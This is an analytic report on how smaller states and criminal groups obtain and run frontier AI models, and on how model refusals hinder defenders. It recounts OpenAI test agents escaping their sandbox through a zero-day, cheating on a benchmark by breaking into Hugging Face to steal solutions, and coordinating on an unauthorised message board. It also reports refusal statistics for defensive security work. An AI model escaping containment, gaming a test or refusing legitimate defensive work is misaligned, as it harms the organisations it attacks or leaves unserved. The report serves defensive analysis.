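In October 2026 Shalev Hulio, a co-founder of NSO who left the company in 2022, argued that every state should run its own AI models on its own computers. Collins (2026), in *‘You want to control your own AI’*, presents this as advice to put national security ahead of reliance on American AI. Hulio calls AI critical infrastructure and says no state should risk losing it because a foreign supplier changes its mind.

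Hulio also sells the solution through Dream, a company he founded with the former Austrian chancellor Sebastian Kurz. HotNews.ro's *De la spart telefoane, la păzit secrete de stat*, a Romanian account of his interview with the *Financial Times*, reports that Dream has about 350 employees, has raised over $400 million and was worth $3 billion in June. Its Atlas platform lets governments build and run specialised models without an outside cloud provider. Dream claims to have sold security tools in more than a dozen countries. Hulio says two governments have installed the AI platform, but the company does not name them.

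The argument is sound even though Hulio profits from it. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit had stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on its servers. Other governments could reasonably conclude that a supplier might do the same to them. A government may also have documents it cannot lawfully send to a foreign company. A small country that ran its own model would be free of a provider's restrictions, so it could let its hospitals examine malicious code without waiting for approval from OpenAI or Anthropic.

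The worry about proliferation comes from the same facts. Many people would say that Microsoft was right to cut off the Israeli unit, and it could do so only because the data was on its servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted over eight months, including hacking, surveillance and biological misuse. Nobody outside a government could detect or stop such misuse on a model the government ran itself. Genians said that Kimsuky's local tools would likewise let it analyse documents without sending them to an outside AI service.

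Hulio regards the government relationships he built at NSO as an asset for Dream, but some of NSO's customers used Pegasus against journalists and politicians. Dream's tools for finding software flaws could also help with attack as well as defence. One of its investors is Tau Capital, an Abu Dhabi firm backed by Sheikh Tahnoun. None of this shows that Dream has helped anyone attack, and its plan to sell small models for tasks such as public procurement suggests a fairly ordinary business.

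States can already download open-weight models without Dream's help, so stopping its sales would not keep AI from a determined government. Dream supplies people who can make a model work for an intelligence agency that lacks that expertise, roughly as NSO did for phones. The concern is therefore strongest for a state with money and a record of abuse but little expertise. For most governments, the case for keeping their own model is stronger than the case against.

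### Weapons programmes in developers' thresholds

A smaller state with a capable model might also use it to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. AI developers publish thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards when a model could give certain people dangerous help. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* collects the developers' descriptions of these people. For weapons, most developers describe novices, small groups or individual experts. G42's policy, for example, refers to an "individual with only introductory biology experience". Only Google DeepMind lists states as attackers, and it does so for hacking rather than weapons.

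Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company also warned that ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible". It still released the model, under the safeguards it already used against the risk of helping people with basic technical training.

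A test can show that a model gives dangerous help, but it is hard to design one that shows it never would. Failing to rule out such help is therefore much weaker evidence than finding it. The uncertainty is greater for states, because a state programme already has scientists, laboratories and a legal way to import equipment. To make a difference, a model would have to improve on what those scientists can do, and testers rarely have a weapons programme to compare the model with.

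Anthropic's policy from April 2026 gives "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of the relevant adversary for novel weapons and does not mention states. The change widens the category, since a rich private group that hired scientists would also fit. North Korea built nuclear weapons without any such model, so AI is not a requirement. These thresholds matter mainly to a developer deciding which governments may have its models, and have little relevance to a hospital planning its defences.

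### What sanctions and indictments have changed

The US Treasury sanctioned Kimsuky in 2023, and three years later Genians found the group assembling AI tools. Microsoft helped the FBI track Onyx Sleet (Microsoft, 2024) before US prosecutors indicted a man linked to the group in July 2024. They accused him of ransomware attacks on American hospitals, whose payments helped fund spying on defence companies. He remains at large, and in the autumn of 2026 Onyx Sleet was mass-producing phishing documents and trying out an agent. South Korea's sanctions on 15 members of North Korean IT organisations, imposed shortly before the Bybit theft, did not prevent it.

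These measures work better on people a court can reach. Chapman received an eight-and-a-half-year sentence in 2025. Three of Project Raven's American staff agreed in 2021 to pay a total of nearly $1.7 million and never to seek a US security clearance again. Their settlement probably discouraged others from taking such jobs. Seizures also help. US authorities recovered about $500,000 in ransom payments and laundered money from the hospital attacks.

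How much outside pressure can affect a smaller state seems to depend mostly on how much the state relies on outsiders. The UAE needs American permission for its chips and has often needed foreign experts, so Washington has a good deal of influence over it. Iran's contractors have companies that other governments can sanction and employees who may want to travel. North Korea's hackers have neither, so pressure on them works mostly through their helpers abroad and the exchanges where they convert stolen cryptocurrency. A state that could replace foreign experts with an AI model would be less vulnerable to this kind of pressure.

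### Where smaller states rank

The label "smaller state" covers at least OC2 to OC4, and a single country can appear in more than one class. The ranks below are judgements based on the public record up to November 2026.

| Adversary and target | What it has beyond an ordinary criminal group | Main weakness | Working rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's best units against cryptocurrency and software companies | Planted employees, long preparation, safety from arrest | Needs outsiders to launder money | OC4 |
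| North Korea's less skilled groups against individual developers | Safety from arrest, malware shared with better groups | Relies on the victim being deceived | OC2 to OC3 |
| The UAE against phones | Bought exploits, hired experts, interception at home | Suppliers can leave and flaws get fixed | OC4 while the supply lasts |
| Iranian state units against a priority target | Interception at home, willingness to destroy | Little public sign of a regular supply of zero-days | High OC3 to OC4 |
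| Iranian contractors against exposed organisations | Safety from arrest | Mostly need neglected systems | OC2 to OC3 |

None of the smaller states reaches OC5. North Korea stole more from Bybit than the $1 billion that RAND allows for an OC5 operation, but OC5 also requires expertise and long-standing access, which money alone doesn't provide.

A state also ranks higher on its own territory, where it can compel a phone company to cooperate or send officials into a building. RAND warns that organisations are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services do this. A phone maker with an office in such a country should rank that government at least OC4 for anything the company keeps there.

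An unrestricted model would help these states in different ways. North Korea already has skilled people, so it would mostly gain the capacity to use its better methods against more organisations. The UAE could depend less on foreigners who may disclose their work or face prosecution. Iran's contractors could improve the most, because a model that finds security flaws could let them stop relying on searches for default passwords.

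A regional hospital can usually plan for the OC3 versions of these adversaries, since none of the three states has much reason to devote its best unit to one hospital. That assumption is less safe for a power company. Iran has shown an interest in industrial controls, and Microsoft reported in October 2026 that a North Korean group had returned to targeting the oil and gas sector for the first time since 2023. In a political crisis, a power company could become a priority target within days, which is far too little time to prepare for OC4.

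## How these actors obtain and run a frontier model

A power company that has only days to prepare needs to know which AI its attackers already have. They can get a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available at the time, in five ways. The ages in the table are measured against the best closed model on general sale. (A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights.)

| Route | Who can use it | Age of the model on arrival | What can stop it |
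|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a hosted service | Almost anyone | None | Refusals, monitoring, account bans |
| Download of open weights | Anyone who can run or rent the machines | About four to seven months | Almost nothing after release |
| Distillation | AI companies, and smaller groups for narrow skills | Months behind the model they copied | Detection, account limits, perhaps sanctions |
| Purchase or licence | States and companies that pass a supplier's checks | None to many months | Export controls, customer checks, contracts |
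| Theft of weights | OC4 groups against leading developers, weaker groups against careless holders of a copy | None, or ahead of release | Security wherever a copy is kept |

### Misusing a hosted service

The easiest route is to use a model that somebody else runs, as the Aur0ra affiliates did. The attacker doesn't need hardware to run the model and gets each new one on the day it goes on sale, but not the versions that developers reserve for approved customers. The provider can still refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts.

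Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee that the leading American companies do this "with mixed success". She said detection was improving, but that companies have to balance preventing misuse against ease of use. Checking every customer as carefully as a bank does would drive away many honest ones.

Attackers can avoid account bans by using other people's models. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec disguised as an unprotected AI service. The operators of an attack tool mistook it for a real model and sent it their full instructions, which told it to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person, looking for targets, stealing data and installing cryptocurrency miners. They also tried to bypass commercial models' refusals. The owner of a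 hijacked model pays the bill, and the provider sees the owner's account instead of the attacker's.

The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people looking for exposed models or trying stolen keys, so the number measures demand rather than successful attacks. Symantec's researchers found that none of the individual techniques was new. They were more concerned that one agent combined them, which lowers the skill a broad campaign requires.

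There is probably also a resale market for stolen model access. In October 2026, criminals twice broke into Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other businesses. Fireworks believes the intruders wanted money and may have planned to sell access to models, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*. A stolen access key presumably carries its owner's permissions, so an approved defender's key would be worth more than an ordinary one. It would stop working once the owner noticed the theft and cancelled it.

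A hospital using an ordinary commercial model therefore has no lead over a criminal who misuses the same service. It can gain one only by using a version the criminal cannot get, or by using the shared model better.

### Downloading open weights

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) summarises the objection of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a developer who releases a model's weights can no longer revoke access or update the safeguards. He is right, though his company competes with free models. Supporters of open weights see this loss of control as the main benefit, because no single company can decide who uses the model. A hospital with its own copy, for example, doesn't depend on a supplier's permission.

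An attacker who wants this freedom has to use an older model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* repeats an earlier Epoch estimate of six months to a year. If the two estimates are comparable, the gap has probably narrowed.

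In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months and warned against drawing wider conclusions from that figure. The warning matters to an assessor because a test task usually has a known solution and nobody trying to stop the model. An open-weight model that has caught up on tests may still be behind inside a hospital's network, where a security team can interrupt it.

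The gap also varies by subject. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on questions about practical problems in laboratory biology, and it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. An average lag of four months can therefore include tasks with hardly any lag.

Early access makes the gap longer for some defenders. The first Glasswing partners received Anthropic's restricted model in April 2026. If AISI's range applied to that model, an open-weight model that matched it on cyber tasks would have been expected between August and November. In June, Anthropic forecast a later date, saying that other companies would need another 6 to 12 months. Neither estimate establishes when such a model actually became available to criminals, but a cautious phone maker would plan for the earlier date.

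Once an open-weight model is released, little can be done to stop an attacker from using it. Websites can remove the file, but other people will already have copies. Governments could ban the use of certain models, an idea with some support in Washington because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. If officials struggle to find the models inside law-abiding companies, they are unlikely to find them on a ransomware group's rented machines, so a ban would mostly restrict law-abiding defenders such as hospitals.

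### Distillation

Distillation is common and often legitimate, for example when a company makes a smaller, cheaper version of its own model. But AI companies' terms forbid customers from distilling their models to build a rival.

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberInsider, the agencies traced the activity to at least late 2024 and counted billions of tokens and millions of requests. The targets were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew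 about the activity.

The advisory lists the American models each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Its broadest claim, quoted by CyberScoop, is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The scale of the requests supports the charge that the companies copied a great deal. It is weaker evidence that copying was the core of their strategy, because it doesn't show how much of a finished model's ability came from copying.

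The White House had made a similar argument in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports a warning by the presidential adviser Michael Kratsios that copies can appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost, and that copying can strip away guardrails. A copy that appears to match the original can do well on the kinds of question its makers collected but worse on long, unfamiliar tasks, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

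#### Whether a smaller actor could do the same

A ransomware group could probably afford the requests. At an illustrative price of $20 per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $20,000 and ten billion would cost $200,000, a fifth of the largest OC3 budget. Stolen keys would make the requests even cheaper, and OpenCode suspected this motive when intruders took its customers' keys.

The training is harder. The group could download a base model, but it would also need several people who know how to select good answers, train the model on them and check whether it has improved. The six companies employ many such people. Most ransomware groups appear to have none, though a rich group or the Gulf states could hire a few.

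Refusals also limit what an attacker can copy. GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5% of the advanced security requests in OpenAI's test, so anyone collecting its answers to such requests would get mostly refusals. General programming skill is easier to copy, and a group could then use it for attacks. A small actor could therefore make a downloaded model better at a few tasks, but it is unlikely to produce a general rival to a frontier model.

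A cartel has little reason to attempt distillation itself, because it can download the results of larger companies' work. Several of the six accused companies publish their weights, and the House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. A cartel that downloads one of these models gets some benefit from distillation without employing anyone who understands it.

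Developers can look for large numbers of similar requests and groups of accounts that behave alike. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information for this purpose. It also describes a bill that would direct the US government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that copy models improperly and consider sanctioning them. Sanctions might deter Alibaba, which operates worldwide, but they would do little to deter a group already wanted for extortion.

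Developers can also make copying easier by mistake. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports the security company Xint's finding that a flaw at OpenAI let researchers move reasoning traces between models. These traces, the intermediate steps a model works through before it answers, are valuable for training because they show how to reach a solution as well as the solution itself. Access to them could therefore make a copy cheaper to build.

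### Buying or licensing a model

Some middle-tier adversaries can simply become customers. A smaller state can sign a contract to run a model on its own computers. A spyware vendor is a registered company that employs security researchers, so it could plausibly describe its work as defensive when it applies for a less restricted model.

How recent the model is depends on the supplier. An American developer normally keeps its newest weights on its own or its cloud partners' machines, so the customer uses a current model under the provider's rules. A customer who insists on holding the weights usually has to accept an open-weight model or one from a smaller developer, with some extra training and support.

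Governments have more influence over this route than over downloads. The United States put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and lifted them after the company added safeguards, according to a video caption published with *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026). The same article describes Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, as quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. A state that cannot get an American licence can therefore use a somewhat weaker Chinese model instead.

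Customer checks should stop most crime groups from buying openly, though a front company might get through. North Korea has placed thousands of workers in foreign companies under false identities, and an application for a software licence is probably easier to fake than months of employment.

Each customer that holds a model's weights is another place they can leak from. In 2023 the weights of Meta's first Llama model appeared online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. In early 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's older models. Neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's systems. A developer can penalise a customer under its contract for such a leak, but it cannot recover the leaked file.

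### Stealing the weights

Theft is the only one of the five routes that could give an attacker a current closed model without a provider monitoring its use. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. A year later, there is still no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's closed model, but criminals have accessed weights at a company that hosts models.

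That company was Fireworks. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators blamed the first breach on a well-known criminal group that wanted money. On 24 October, intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider and took datasets and other AI-related data. Inc. Russia relays a company statement of 9 November that lists model weights among the compromised data, and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, also lists them.

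The first breach may also have exposed models. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg, reports that the intruders in that breach reached partly built models in some cases.

It is unclear whose weights they were. Fireworks mainly gives developers access to open models, so the thieves may have taken files that anyone could already download. They may also have taken versions that customers had trained for their own use, which would be a loss for those customers but would not give a criminal a model as good as the best closed one. The case still shows that an ordinary crime group can reach weights held by a company with more than 10,000 customers.

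#### What lawmakers have asked

Members of Congress have tried twice in 2026 to find out how often thieves try to steal models. In April, senators wrote to the heads of nine companies, asking among other things whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had a policy of telling the government about threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The senators also asked how the companies vet and monitor staff with special access, and requested answers by 20 May (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026).

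On 30 September Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights, and for details of their defences. Reuters broke the story, and Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* is a French translation of it. Reuters noted that few cases of weight theft are known, whereas there are many reports of distillation.

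Khanna warned that model theft by a hostile group without state backing could endanger all of humanity. Nothing on the public record supports so strong a claim about 2026 models, at least for hacking. His request for data is easier to defend, because a developer may not notice a theft, or may have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only moderate evidence that none has happened.

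#### Which attackers developers say they can stop

When Anthropic introduced stronger protection for its weights in May 2025, it gave one of the clearest public statements of which attackers a developer expects to stop. It said the protection should work against hacktivists, criminal groups and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders, states that single the company out, and the few private groups with comparable resources. In RAND's terms, Anthropic claimed to resist roughly OC3 but not OC4. One measure limited how fast data could leave the company's network, which helps because weights are large. Copying 744 GB takes about an hour and 40 minutes at one gigabit per second, but about a week at ten megabits per second.

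NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports, from the company's stock market filing, that Anthropic has since delayed training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen safeguards against theft. A delay that long is expensive, so it is better evidence of concern than a statement in a policy.

OpenAI's difficulties show why insiders are the hardest threat to guard against. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who said staff had raised concerns since before ChatGPT's release in 2022. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. They say he was in regular contact with a Saudi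 royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture.

No court has tested those charges yet, and they concern a recorder rather than model weights. Contact with one royal also doesn't prove that the Saudi government was involved. But if prosecutors are right, someone with access to OpenAI's offices had a connection to a wealthy smaller state and was willing to spy. Anthropic's claim left out this kind of insider. OpenAI replied that its recent actions show that its security programme is working, and it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in August.

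If AI developers can resist OC3 attacks, most ransomware groups and nearly all cartels will fail if they attack developers directly. North Korea's best units are the middle-tier adversary most likely to succeed, because they rank as OC4 against software companies such as AI developers, and because North Korea already gets its workers hired under false names.

### What it costs to run a copy

Anyone who downloads, buys or steals weights then needs hardware to run them. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, reportedly has 744 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, the model needs about 744 GB of memory. A common type of server has eight accelerators, the chips that do the calculations, each with 141 GB of memory. Together they hold 1,128 GB, enough for the model with 384 GB to spare.

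Rental prices change often and differ between suppliers. At an assumed $3 per accelerator per hour, a machine with eight accelerators costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 for a year of continuous use.

The spare memory limits how many agents can share the machine. They all use the same copy of the model, but each needs memory to keep track of what it has read and done. If a long task takes 8 GB per agent, 48 agents fit, and 1,000 agents need 21 machines. The true figure depends on the model's design and the length of the task, and could easily be half or double that.

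| Agents at once | Machines | Year's rent at $2 an hour per accelerator | At $3 | At $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | $140,000 | $210,000 | $350,000 |
| 100 | 3 | $420,000 | $630,000 | $1.05 million |
| 1,000 | 21 | $2.9 million | $4.4 million | $7.4 million |

Speed could be a tighter limit than memory. If a full machine produces 2,000 tokens a second, each of the 48 agents gets about 42, or roughly 30 words a second, which is much faster than a person types. At that rate and $24 an hour, a thousand tokens would cost a third of a cent, consistent with RAND's estimate of under half a cent for a 2024 model.

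An OC3 operation can therefore afford a useful number of agents. Running a hundred for six months would cost about $315,000, less than a third of its maximum budget. Running a thousand for a year would need an OC4 budget. That would cost about 2% of what Conti earned in 2021, but close to half the income of the average ransomware group in 2025, which was less than $10 million.

Most groups would have no use for a thousand agents, because someone has to choose targets, notice when an agent is doing useless work and decide what to do with the results. LockBit paid one of its developers about $10,000 a month. At that wage, two engineers to keep the system running would cost more than renting one machine.

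Controls on chip sales are unlikely to prevent operations of this size. Twenty-one machines contain 168 accelerators, less than 0.5 per cent of the 35,000-chip allowance that the United States gave G42. A group that cannot rent under its own name could try a front company or hijack machines, as the intruders at Fireworks did when they ran an unauthorised workload on its development computers.

A stolen closed model might cost more to run than GLM-5.2. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but one three times as large as GLM-5.2 would almost fill two machines, leaving room for only three agents at 8 GB each.

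### Why a stolen copy ages

Stolen weights stay as they were at the time of the theft. Within months, the developer will probably have released a better model, and its customers, including the phone maker, will have moved to it.

Open-weight models also catch up with stolen ones. If a group steals the best closed model on the day of its release and open-weight models lag by four months, anyone will be able to download an equally capable model about four months later. On AISI's range for cyber tasks, the advantage lasts four to seven months. Stealing the model before release adds however long the developer would have held it back. An organisation that spends a year planting an employee at an AI company therefore gains a lead of perhaps half a year over groups that wait for an open-weight equivalent.

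The copy's training data also stops at a fixed date, so it doesn't cover phone software that Apple releases afterwards or flaws that researchers publish later. The holder can give the model new documents, which helps with a particular task but does not improve the model itself. Meanwhile, defenders with the same model will have used it to search their own products, so some of the flaws it can find will already have fixes.

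A developer supports its model with much more than the weights:

- **Training staff** can correct weaknesses and teach the model new skills. A holder without them can run the copy but will struggle to improve it.
- **Tools** let the model run programs, keep notes during a long task and check its own work. A thief who takes only the weights has to build these or adapt public ones, and the model may perform worse with tools it did not train on.
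- **Updates** replace the whole model every few months. The thief can get the next version only by stealing again, from a developer that may by then have found and closed the way in.

These shortages matter least to North Korea, which has programmers it can assign to the work for years. A cartel would depend on hired specialists, the same weakness that helped the FBI listen to Guzmán's calls. Most ransomware groups are between the two, since they can write software but have little experience training models.

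For most middle-tier adversaries, then, an open-weight model is a better choice than a stolen one. The exception is a model whose abilities no open-weight developer has matched, particularly one that its maker never puts on general sale. This also depends on companies continuing to give their best weights away. The House Homeland Security Committee thinks China's developers have begun to make money from the users they attracted with free models. If those companies started to keep their strongest models closed, a stolen copy could stay ahead of any free model for a year or more, and security at AI developers would matter much more to potential victims such as hospitals than it does now.

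## What restrictions cost a defender

Defenders can download open-weight models as easily as attackers can. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, badly needed one in July 2026, when the commercial models it was using to investigate a break-in refused to examine much of the evidence. This is the most detailed public case of how restrictions hinder a defender in a real attack.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

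The attacker was a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI had given them hacking problems from a benchmark called ExploitGym, with weaker safeguards than its customers get and no open connection to the internet. The agents found a zero-day in the test environment and escaped. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them were using an unauthorised message board. The agents were trying to cheat, according to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions and set out to steal them.

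The agents got in through the system that processes datasets, collected passwords and access keys, and spread to other groups of servers. Investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July. noze's summary, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, puts 44% of them on Saturday 11 July. Most actions failed, but one stolen credential gave the agents administrator control of several groups of servers, because someone had given it far too many permissions by mistake. The agents read five datasets connected with the test. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model.

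Hugging Face uses AI to sort its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with connecting the signals that exposed the intrusion. The company could have discovered the intrusion sooner, because several monitoring tools produced alerts during the attack. But noze reports that these alerts were not given enough priority, so nobody saw the full extent of the attack while the agents were carrying it out. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

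Hugging Face's team had to analyse more than 17,000 logged events to find out what the agents had done. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as saying that they "refused a large part of that work". The analysis involved submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The attack data and stolen credentials also never left the company.

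The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that the team found after working out the encoding. A company that found only that quarter would not know which other passwords the intruder held. It could still change all its passwords, which is slower but requires no AI.

Some accounts exaggerate what GLM-5.2 did. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, says it detected the attack, and TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM-5.2 AI model* credits it with containing the attack. Hugging Face mentions using it only for the analysis. The team ended the intrusion by cutting network access, closing the flaw, replacing credentials and rebuilding machines, all of which it could do even if a hosted model refused to help. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training organisation,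 adds that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell leftover test code from real malicious software. GLM-5.2 did not refuse the work, but its analysis did not make the evidence clear enough to avoid this rebuilding.

### What the case can show about a middle-tier adversary

OpenAI's test agents differed from a middle-tier adversary in two important ways. Their main model was an internal one that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as highly capable and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. It was probably better than anything a ransomware group could download that month. The agents were also careless. An analysis by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that they made little effort to hide and showed "clumsy behaviors that no human would choose", according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson.

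The agents also weren't trying to do damage. A Hugging Face employee noticed that they had sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result, whereas a ransomware affiliate would have run the commands for real. A middle-tier attacker in July would therefore probably have had less skilled AI than in this case, but would have done more harm.

The lessons about defence apply better to middle-tier adversaries. Hugging Face began its investigation without knowing who the intruder was, so it had to respond much as it would have to a criminal gang. The hosted models refused because of what the evidence contained, and a hospital investigating an Aur0ra attack would have to send them similar material.

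This remedy would be harder for a hospital than for Hugging Face, which employs people who run AI models for a living. A hospital could afford a machine able to run GLM-5.2, which costs about $4,000 a week at the rental price assumed earlier. But it would also need someone who can set the model up and permission to put sensitive logs on it, and might have to arrange both at a weekend while the intruder is still active. Lee warns that "an exception process is not a fallback" and therefore advises testing a model in advance.

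Hugging Face was also lucky with the timing, because GLM-5.2 had been available for only about a month. Graphistry, a company that tested the model on security investigations, told Axios that it was the first open-weight model the company would recommend for nearly frontier-level security work (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). If the agents had escaped in May, the team would probably have had to use a weaker model.

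### How often models refuse defensive work

The best figures by task come from the student competition mentioned earlier, in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from it. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%, counting deflections and answers too vague to use as refusals.

| Defensive task | Share of requests refused |
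|---|---|
| System hardening (closing unneeded services, tightening settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | None |

Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 2.72 times as often as similar requests without them. Defenders who said they were authorised to do the work were refused more often than those who did not (21.8% against 11.6%). People may mention their authority more often when a request is sensitive, but the statements themselves also seem to have increased refusals, because the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed them from the same requests. Developers have some reason to distrust such statements, since an attacker can type the same words.

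These rates are a poor guide to current models. The competition took place in April 2025 and used models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The researchers also identified refusals by matching phrases, which can misclassify answers. Alex Levinson, a co-author of the study, says restrictions have tightened since, but his team has not repeated the test.

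The harm refusals do also depends on whether the defender has another way to do the work, which the refusal rate doesn't measure. Hardening has the highest refusal rate in the table, but an administrator can usually do it from a published checklist. Malware analysis has a lower rate but fewer substitutes, since a hospital without a specialist may have nobody else to ask.

For newer models, the best evidence is about finding flaws. *MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on attacking 13 Android apps in a test environment, which is close to how a phone maker tests its own software. Claude Opus 4.8 refused in 25.0% of its runs and Opus 5 in 42.4%, although Anthropic had verified the researchers for security work. Most of these refusals ended the run. The researchers saw no refusals from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GLM-5.2.

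| Model | Runs with a refusal | Distinct flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None seen | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | None seen | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.4% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.0% | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | None seen | 6 |

Opus 5 refused in two runs out of five and still found more flaws than GLM-5.2, which never refused. A phone maker that dropped a strong model because of its refusals could therefore find fewer flaws. The gap of four flaws is weak evidence, because there were only two attempts at each task and the Claude models ran in different software from the others.

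A model's refusals also vary between users. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, describes how his team asked for a security review of its own open-source program. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Zhang and colleagues never saw refuse, mapped out possible attacks and then would not continue. Fable 5 also refused. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Differences in wording, account or date could explain the difference from Zhang and colleagues' results, so a hospital should test its typical requests on its own account before it relies on a model.

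### Which tasks suffer from which restriction

A defender can have requests refused, lose time waiting for approval, get a weaker model because it has not proved who it is, or lose the service altogether. The table gives a judgement of where each of these burdens falls.

| Cost | Tasks that suffer most | Tasks that barely suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of legitimate work | Forensics, proving that a flaw is exploitable, testing one's own systems | Monitoring, installing fixes, backups |
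| Waiting for approval | Cutting off machines, blocking accounts, changing controls | Forensics, finding flaws, monitoring, backups |
| A weaker model | Difficult forensics, finding unknown flaws | Sorting routine alerts, installing fixes, backups |
| Loss of service | Everything that runs on the model, including AI monitoring | Backups, fixes that ordinary software installs |

Restrictions barely affect backups in any row, and barely affect patching in three of the four, because both depend mainly on staff, ordinary software and planned downtime. A defender with no AI could also have taken many of the measures that would have limited the Hugging Face intrusion. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends isolating systems that run outside code, giving each account only the permissions it needs and making credentials expire quickly.

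#### Waiting for approval

On the busiest day at Hugging Face, the agents averaged about 320 actions an hour. If a power company's engineer took half an hour to approve cutting off a machine, an attacker at that pace could attempt about 160 more actions. Most would fail, but one over-privileged credential may be enough for the attack to succeed.

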